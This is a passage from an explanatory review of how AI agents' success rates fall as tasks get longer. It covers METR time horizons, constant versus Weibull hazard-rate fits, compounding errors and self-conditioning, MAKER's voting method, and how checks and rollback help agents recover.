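The curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, which needs two numbers per agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

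People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes. He also noted that the human results pooled workers of different ability, which would make success fall more slowly even if each worker had a constant hazard rate.

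### From a constant to a falling hazard rate

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton tested the constant hazard rate by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive. It adds one number, the shape k:

success rate = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's half-life curve. The hazard rate falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

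In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published the following month, Ord withdrew the claim of a constant hazard rate. Ord did so because k, the extra parameter in the new curve, was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Newer models had lower hazard rates at every task length, but the shape of their hazard curves had hardly changed.

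The shape parameter k strongly affects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and k = 0.6, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter each time the task length doubles.

| | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (typical agent) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 12-minute task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a 2-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
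| Success on an 8-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |

At the same 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on tasks longer than the horizon and less on shorter ones. The bottom-right figure, a tenth of a second, is too short for any useful task, so if the curve holds that far, people fail more than 1% of tasks at any practical length.

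METR's results for GPT-5 are closer to the Weibull curve than to a constant hazard rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported that METR put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Given that 50% horizon, a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts 21 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a wider gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts them at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. Even the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, closer to that of people, and was puzzled when its fitted value was similar to other agents'.

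An error in METR's analysis may explain part of the gap. METR reported in March 2026 that its software had been making every curve too shallow, which lowered the 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. The figures above for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction. They also come from METR's fitted curve rather than a direct count of successes at each length, so they are only a loose check on the alternatives.

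### Why the 99% horizon is so uncertain

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic curve. Both fitted the data well, the log-logistic slightly better, but their predictions differed at high success rates. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic's. For the hypothetical two-hour agent, a factor of 20 would be the difference between 6 seconds and 2 minutes.

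The size of this disagreement depends on how closely the curves match at other success rates. A log-logistic curve with the same 50% and 80% horizons as the k = 0.6 agent has a 99% horizon of 14 seconds, only about twice the Weibull's. A 20-fold gap therefore suggests that the fitted curves also differed at more moderate success rates. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance, but he considers the true 99% horizon very uncertain.

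More statistical work on the same data has not settled the question. For its March note, METR removed one family of related tasks at a time, fitted various curves to the rest, and predicted the results on the removed tasks. Log-logistic curves that all had the same steepness predicted best. The Weibull and most other versions of the log-logistic performed about equally well.

Agents' occasional failures on very easy tasks cause much of the distortion in the fitted log-logistic curve. The curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so accommodating them flattens the whole curve. METR demonstrated this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

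METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result, since a 1% failure rate in a set of 228 tasks is only about two failures. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates to each other, but the growth rate alone isn't enough to work out how long 99% horizons are now.

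### Does an agent become safer as it works?

METR's data can't show whether an agent is less likely to make a mistake in its second hour of work than in its first, although a falling hazard rate seems to imply that it is. The data include how long each task takes a person and whether the agent succeeded, but not when the agent went wrong. Hamilton and Ord inferred the hazard rate by comparing long tasks with different, shorter ones.

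A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of its tasks and 45 minutes on the other half, and its risk per minute never changes during a task. It completes these shares of the tasks:

| Task length | Easy half | Hard half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 98% | 83% | 91% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 50% | under 0.1% | 25% |

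A single two-hour half-life would give a 6% success rate at eight hours, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 would give 20%. The mixture gives 25%, even though the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. By two hours, most attempts that haven't failed are on easy tasks, so the average risk of failure per minute is less than half what it was at the start.

Ord pointed out in a 2025 footnote that the average curve could have a falling hazard rate even if the rate was constant on every individual task. He wrote this before the evidence against a constant hazard rate appeared.

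GPT-5's results are good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks, not two thirds.

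GPT-5's 50% horizon is therefore a better description of a set of tasks than of any one task. A company that repeatedly needs the same two-hour job done might find that the agent nearly always succeeds or never does.

The mixture also affects Ord's example of two days' work. If Monday's and Tuesday's jobs are parts of one project, both may be easy for the agent or both may be hard. The mixed agent above has a 37% chance of completing two two-hour parts of the same project, compared with the 25% given by multiplying the averages.

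An agent might really improve during a run, for example by learning how a program works in the first hour and making fewer mistakes in the second. But METR's curves don't justify relaxing supervision after two hours. Even if runs that are still on course carry less risk, a manager usually can't tell whether the agent has already made a fatal mistake.

### What happens when the tasks stay alike?

The mixture matters less when long tasks are just longer versions of short ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) tested nine models on tasks of this kind. The models tracked account balances, followed the value of a variable, edited a string of text, or traced a hidden chain in which each tool reply revealed the next link. A program checked every answer exactly.

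The nine models ranged from a Llama with about a billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. Three were commercial: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. All were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so we can learn little about current agents from their absolute scores.

Mittal analysed 10,664 trajectories and concluded that success follows a "geometric law", the pⁿ formula. The formula fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But Mittal did not test a Weibull curve, which includes pⁿ as the case k = 1, so the better fit doesn't show that the hazard rate is constant.

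The chain task results are a better test because, under a constant hazard rate, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate. The table shows four of the nine models.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

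If the chance of failure at each step stayed constant, a model's success rate on 16-step tasks would be the square of its rate on eight-step tasks. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the eight-step tasks, so it would be expected to complete about 75% of the 16-step tasks, but it completed 13%. DeepSeek-V3 would be expected to complete 45% and completed 27%. The scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs for each model at each task length. With that few runs, chance could explain DeepSeek-V3's shortfall, but not Qwen2.5-72B's.

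Qwen's hazard rate therefore rose with task length, the opposite of Hamilton's finding. GPT-4o-mini's success rate also fell far too steeply for a constant hazard rate, from 100% at four steps to 20% at eight. But a smaller Qwen model improved from 7% at four steps to 33% at sixteen, which doesn't fit any curve that falls with length.

Mittal also infers a rising hazard rate from accuracy within runs, which fell from 58% of steps in the first third to 44% in the last third. This evidence is weaker because the hazard rate concerns the first failure, while these percentages include steps taken after an agent had already gone wrong. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered, so accuracy would fall even if the risk of a first mistake stayed constant.

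Mittal's study forecasts 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on hundred-step ones, but these figures don't follow from its own law. With the study's average success rate of 0.61 per step, the law gives about 2% for eight steps (0.61⁸) and practically zero for a hundred (0.61¹⁰⁰). The forecasts may instead average separate curves for each model and task. If so, the most reliable combinations of model and task would account for nearly all the success at 100 steps, just as easy tasks do in the mixture above.

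Mittal's results and METR's are compatible if the falling hazard rate in METR's data comes from differences between tasks. Mittal's 16-step tasks repeat the same kind of step as the eight-step ones, which removes most of those differences. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies also used different models and very different work. A cleaner test would run current agents many times on each of several lengths of the same realistic task and record the first mistake the agent doesn't correct.

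### METR's horizons in late 2026

METR's original tasks became too easy for the best models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The next month, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the uncertainty interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had little basis for an upper limit because there were few tasks that the model consistently failed. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

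Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The doubling time in METR's first study was seven months. At the newer pace, horizons grow about tenfold each year, compared with about threefold at the older one.

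An agent with a 50% horizon of one 40-hour work week can still have a very short 99% horizon. The 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes with a constant hazard rate and about 2 minutes with a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. At the current pace, it would take almost two years to reach 40 hours in the first case and about three years in the second, provided that the shape of the curve stays the same.

Longer tasks are also harder to time. The human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, and METR reported in its March note that such estimates can be far off. About 80% of them fell within a factor of four of the true length, so even one of these could put a 10-hour task at 40 hours. The longest estimates are especially likely to be too high, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models.

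Errors of this kind affect the horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes sense because multiplying every task's length by the same factor multiplies every model's horizon by that factor too.

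The growth rate could still be biased if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and newer models' horizons would be too low relative to older ones'. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether this happened.

The horizons mostly cover work that a program can grade. METR's update included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has warned that horizons on different kinds of valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude.

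### Success rates inside OpenAI

Measuring agents on a company's own work avoids some of the limits of a fixed test. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The longer tasks take about twice as long as the shorter ones, so with a constant hazard rate the second row should be roughly the square of the first, or 5% in March and 21% in October. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts 11% and 31%, much closer to the actual 13% and 35%. Like METR's figures, OpenAI's show success falling more slowly than the half-life model predicts.

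These results don't show why success falls more slowly. Researchers may give an agent a long task only when it looks suitable, which would make the long tasks easier per hour than the short ones. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have delegated different work as the models improved, according to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rise since March could therefore overstate or understate how much the models improved.

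Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, but high success rates require very short tasks. The November essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon for internal work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 to 41 times as long.

The 16-minute figure is roughly consistent with the table. If the typical tasks in the two rows take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a Weibull curve through the October results gives an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes. A constant hazard rate matched to the 46% figure would give 49 minutes. The Weibull estimate is crude because it uses only two broad categories, but it shows that an agent can complete nearly half of its three-hour tasks and still fail one in five that take only minutes.

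The gap with the benchmarks has several possible causes. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while a researcher's request may be vague or depend on earlier conversations. Task length also depends on who is timed. The essay cites an estimate that a field expert might finish some of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than METR's professionals did. An agent with a ten-hour horizon on METR's scale could therefore have a one-hour horizon measured against an expert colleague. That would explain much of the gap, but not a full factor of 33.

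The kind of work matters as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing software to serve models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. A manager who knows only that a job takes three hours would expect the agent to succeed about half the time, but the actual rate for that kind of work could be much higher or lower.

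## Why do errors build up, and when do agents recover?

The pⁿ model treats every step as equally risky, whatever happened before it. In real runs, one mistake can cause others. An agent may build on a wrong result, reach a situation its training didn't cover, or copy its own earlier errors. It may also lose track of its instructions or keep repeating an action that has already failed.

### Building on a wrong result

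*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a table from a database but fails to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis uses this table, so all the totals are too high, even if the agent writes each later query perfectly.

Once someone finds this mistake, the agent can fix it just by correcting the table and rerunning the later queries. Finding it is harder, because the totals look plausible and no tool returns an error.

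### Drifting away from the training data

Language models first learn by imitating text, and some developers also train agents on records of successful runs. These records contain few examples of recovering from a mistake.

Robotics researchers saw errors build up when they trained programs to copy expert drivers. An expert who stays in the middle of the road never shows how to steer back from the edge. When the program drifts slightly, it encounters a view that wasn't in its training data, makes a worse error and drifts further.

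In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved how bad this can get. Suppose a program chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters. Over T steps, its expected number of mistakes can be as high as

T² × ε.

At each of the T steps, the program has about an ε chance of making its first mistake, which can then lead to errors at all the remaining steps, up to T of them. The average number of errors per run is therefore at most about εT². If ε is 0.1% and the task has 100 steps, this bound is 10 errors, whereas independent errors would average 0.1. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. Some tasks reach this worst case, but many don't.

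The ability to recover changes the result. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra cost of the whole run is then at most

u × T × ε.

If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only linearly with the task's length. If a wrong action does permanent damage, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. An agent that selects the wrong flight can choose another before paying, but even an expert may be unable to undo a non-refundable purchase.

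In this second formula, ε is the program's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues designed their training method, DAgger, to lower that rate. The program acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and the program is trained again with those answers added to its training data. Errors therefore grow linearly only if mistakes are reversible and the program can handle the situations that follow them.

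Later work shows that quadratic growth isn't inevitable, even when a program learns only from recorded demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses training with the logarithmic loss, which is also standard for language models. This loss penalizes a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. With this loss and a fixed number of demonstrations, the guaranteed limit on how much worse the program does than the expert over the whole task grows only linearly with task length.

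That result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the model can match the expert exactly. When the expert's choices vary, quadratic growth can return. People write and solve problems in many ways, so the more favourable result doesn't clearly apply to language models.

### Copying its own errors

A model can also become less accurate because its context contains its own earlier mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-conditioning and tests it with a very simple task. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. Each turn gives the model one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning, because each turn supplies the next word, and no outside knowledge, because the list stays in the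 context.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first addition. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This score also fell during the runs, so the models were making new errors more often, not just carrying old ones forward.

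The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduced it. Self-conditioning reduced it further as the share of wrong answers rose.

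Larger models could complete many more turns. When the history contained no errors, the largest models tested, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still close to perfect at turn 100, so scale had largely solved the loss of accuracy caused by length alone. But these models were still less accurate when errors were planted in the history. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because language models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, so they may continue a series of wrong totals with another wrong total.

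The effect disappeared in Qwen3's "thinking" versions, which write out their working before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers rather than likely text. Another is that the software deletes the working from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn without it. The experiment doesn't show which matters more. However, ordinary models still self-conditioned when the researchers prompted them to reason step by step, so written working alone isn't enough to remove the effect.

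Reasoning also let models do far more within a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once without reasoning. Among models that used reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, each with at least 80% accuracy.

It's less clear how much self-conditioning affects agents on realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These shares are rough because they include broad problems such as illogical plans and misjudged progress. Nobody tested whether adding or removing errors in those runs changed the outcome.

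### Lost instructions and repetitive loops

In another example from Wang and colleagues, a shopping agent has to buy a new product, not a refurbished one. It sets the "Condition: New" filter, browses for a long time, and then puts a "Renewed" item in the cart. The instruction is still in its context, but the model no longer acts on it. In other runs, the instruction is gone from the context because the scaffold cut or summarized the history to save space.

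Repeating the instruction just before the purchase might prevent the first failure. Preventing the second requires a scaffold that never deletes instructions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes summaries as risky here. A summary written to keep task-relevant details may leave out a safety rule, because the rule doesn't matter until the agent is about to break it.

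Loops often begin with an action that has no effect. For example, an agent clicks a button, the page doesn't change, and the agent clicks again and again. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a study of web agents that completed 40% to 50% of tasks when given each task alone, but under 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history. The necessary information was still in the context. The agents mostly failed because they lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops.

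A larger context window may not prevent this. Chen, Wang and Qu describe Vending-Bench, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to the context window filling up.

### Where longer tasks break

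Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called HORIZON to study how agents fail as tasks of the same kind get longer. It covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as a permission check, or by joining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 trajectories, with GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet as the main models.

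As tasks got longer, agents' success usually fell slowly at first and then sharply. The sharp drop came after only a slight increase in length on websites, and later on operating systems and databases. The robot's success fell steeply from the start. These differences don't show how many steps an agent can manage in each setting, because one extra level of length might add a single permission check to one task and a whole new job to another.

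Joining separate tasks also lowers the success rate when errors don't build up at all, as in the pⁿ model.

The study sorts failures into seven categories. The last three in this table are rare on short tasks.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A database's column names change, and the agent keeps using the old ones |
| Instruction | Asked for "churned users", the agent makes up its own definition |
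| False assumption | The agent assumes that the user owns certain files and doesn't check |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before the data transfer is complete |
| History error accumulation | The agent treats a failed command as successful and runs others that depend on it |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignores a rule that is still in its context |
| Memory limitation | The agent loses figures it read earlier because the context overflowed |

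Four of the seven error categories (environment, instruction, planning and history) made up 72.5% of the failures. Wang and colleagues consider planning errors and forgetting the main obstacles on long tasks.

A language model assigned most of these labels, and the right label is often debatable. Two human experts' agreement on 40 failed runs was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's agreement with one human was 0.84, so it may partly have matched that person's habits. Wang and colleagues also conclude that stronger models alone probably won't solve these problems, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a few 2025 models.

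### Ten open models on short and long tasks

*Beyond pass@1* tested ten models whose weights anyone can download, from Llama 3.1 8B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. Its 396 tasks ranged from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. Each model attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed attempts. The study proposes four metrics:

- The Reliability Decay Curve plots pass^k against task length.
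- The Graceful Degradation Score gives partial credit for the subtasks an agent completes, weighted by importance.
- The Variance Amplification Factor divides the variance of the results on long tasks by the variance on short ones.
- The Meltdown Onset Point is the step at which an agent's use of tools becomes disorganized.

The partial-credit scores, averaged over the ten models, depended heavily on the type of work.

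| Type of work | Under 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Document work probably held steady because a task that takes a person a long time can take an agent only a few steps. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes require only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks that take people just as long. With fewer steps, the agent has fewer chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can affect fewer later steps.

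The software average also combines two groups of models with very different success rates. On software tasks longer than 30 minutes, five models fully succeeded in 70% to 82% of attempts, and none of the other five exceeded 21%.

The calculation in *Beyond pass@1* doesn't support its claim that errors compound faster than the pⁿ model predicts. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. The paper assumes that the 30-to-120-minute tasks are four times as long as the shortest ones, which gives a predicted success rate of 33%, compared with an actual rate of 22%. But those tasks take people at least six times as long, which lowers the prediction to 19% or less.

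The study treats a high Variance Amplification Factor as a sign of a capable model, but most of the pattern arises because yes-or-no results vary most when the success rate is near 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% on the shorter tasks to 83.2% on the longer ones. That change alone would multiply the variance by 2.4, close to the reported factor of 2.6.

The meltdown metric flags a run when the variety of tools in five consecutive calls rises above a threshold, which requires at least four different tools. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, changes it and runs the tests could therefore count as melting down, while one that repeats the same call forever would not. Two of the study's best models had the most meltdowns, with 19% of DeepSeek V3's longest runs flagged, but this may only mean that those models used a wider range of tools.

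A simple memory add-on did more harm than good. It let the agent save notes, which the scaffold included in the model's input at every step. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, no model's partial-credit score improved. Kimi K2.5's fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and Mistral 24B's from 0.71 to 0.58. The study classes six models as harmed and four as unaffected, but it counts the same drop of 0.03 as harm for two models and as neutral for a third.

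Saving notes uses steps and rereading them uses tokens, and the study limited both. A scaffold with looser limits or better-chosen notes might do better. The results don't show whether the agents also saved wrong facts and then relied on them.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that errors don't have to build up. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, any one of which would have spoiled the solution if it were wrong. In the puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

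MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and asked it for only one move per call. Each call contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no earlier history. The model returned the next move and the resulting position.

MAKER repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. An answer could win 3–0, or 4–1 if one call disagreed. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a required lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

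pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The table shows how this works for a model that gets 99.9% of single moves right, roughly the accuracy in the experiment.

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong move about a thousand times less likely, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length.

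The method depends on isolating the steps. A single move is short enough that many calls can give exactly the same answer, and the next call needs only the position of the disks. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, only about one answer in 22,000 would be entirely correct. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, solving the puzzle would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

Voting also requires that the calls don't share the same errors. Suppose a step is confusing, and the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the right answer wins only 23% of the time, compared with 40% for a single call. Similarly, if a passenger's message is ambiguous and the model tends to misread the date, ten copies of the agent may agree on the wrong flight.

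In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 sampled steps twice, and no step failed both times. But in the full run, a few steps were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds. To reduce shared errors, MAKER discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had gone wrong early on.

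The results on voting differ between studies. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, a majority vote helped only slightly, probably because every vote came from the same long history, so the same distractions affected all of them.

Towers of Hanoi is an unusually convenient task because Meyerson and colleagues supplied a correct strategy, and a short computer program could solve the puzzle without a language model. Their experiment shows that a system can carry out a known plan almost perfectly, but it doesn't show that the system can find the plan. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents (2026)* describes MAKER as splitting a task into steps and checking each one. The paper's theory excludes debates between agents, which people sometimes propose as a check, because an agent can be persuasive and wrong.

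### When checks and rollback work

Splitting a long task into shorter parts doesn't by itself remove errors. *Beyond pass@1* recommends splitting and estimates that it could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, the model's rate on the shortest tasks. But if a task has four short parts and the agent completes each 92.9% of the time, it completes all four only 74% of the time.

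The improvement comes from checking each part and trying again. Suppose a test catches every failure, and the agent can return to the last correct state and retry once, independently of the first attempt. Each part then succeeds 99.5% of the time, and the whole task succeeds 98% of the time. Splitting the task helps because it makes the test easier and limits how much work the agent has to repeat.

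To catch an error, a check has to bring in information or computation that doesn't share the agent's mistake. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total at every turn. Gemma models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context and their accuracy collapsed. The Qwen thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Chen, Wang and Qu report a similar pattern in the research they survey, where models don't reliably improve their reasoning just by reviewing it, but do better with outside evidence.

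External checks can greatly improve agents' results. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips that must meet many requirements at once, GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan 0.6% of the time, according to Albayaydh and colleagues. A stronger reasoning model reached about 10%, and the best system that combined a model with external plan-checking programs reached about 65%. These systems differed in other ways too, so the checks may not account for the whole gain.

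A check helps only if the agent can correct the error. Software has better tests than most kinds of work, and programmers can restore an earlier version of a file, yet software scores fell the most in *Beyond pass@1*. A failed test may not show how to fix the problem, and a model that never finds the right repair will fail however often it restores the last working version.

Clearing the history involves a similar trade-off. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, showing the model only its most recent turns reduced self-conditioning, because old errors dropped out of its context. The model could do without the older turns because it needed only the latest total. In a customer service task, the same method could delete the customer's instructions. A safer scaffold would keep the instructions and verified results, and discard failed attempts.

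Errors are most likely to build up when later steps depend on a result that is hard to test, such as a misread figure in a market report, or when actions are permanent, such as a series of payments. An agent is much more likely to recover when it converts files to a format that a program can verify or writes code with thorough tests, provided it can produce a correct version within a few attempts.

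Many tasks contain both steps that an agent can safely repeat and steps that it may not be able to undo. A booking agent can repeat a flight search freely, but changing the ticket may cost money that it can't recover. A check is most useful just before the agent calls `update_reservation_flights`, when the scaffold can still compare the chosen date with the passenger's request.

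## Do more capable models behave more stably?

A more capable model tends to be more consistent on tasks it has nearly mastered and less consistent on tasks it has only begun to solve, because consistency depends on the success rate. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance that one of two runs succeeds and the other fails is 2p(1 − p). This chance is 0 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and highest when it succeeds half the time.

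Suppose a new model has a 50% time horizon of 20 hours, ten times as long as the old model's. At the pace METR measured in late 2026, such a gain takes about a year. With a constant hazard rate, the results on one task of each length would change like this:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour task: success rate | 50% | 93% |
| Two-hour task: two runs end differently | 50% | 13% |
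| 20-hour task: success rate | 0.1% | 50% |
| 20-hour task: two runs end differently | 0.2% | 50% |

A company that keeps giving its agent the same two-hour job gets steadier results from the new model. If it moves on to 20-hour jobs, the agent will again succeed only about half the time. The old model was far more consistent on 20-hour jobs only because it almost always failed them.

### Consistent success and consistent failure

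Several studies have found that stronger models vary less. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports that, across 8,000 runs on 200 questions, the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also acted the most consistently. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) tested agents that speed up programs for graphics processors. The standard deviation of the results was 5% to 7% of the mean with GPT-5.2 and 13% to 15% with the smaller GPT-5-mini. These percentages cover slightly different setups of the agent, so they reflect both variation between runs and sensitivity to the setup.

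Weak agents can be just as stable as capable ones. *SWE-NFI* (2026) asked coding agents to improve software without changing what it does, and one agent built on GPT-4.1 scored 0.0 in all five runs.

Consistency on hard questions can be equally misleading. In the 200-question experiment, consistent behaviour usually went with correct answers, but this reversed on the 36 hardest questions, where the scoring marked 52 of 61 consistent results (85%) as wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct but worded differently, so the true share of wrong answers was closer to 60%.

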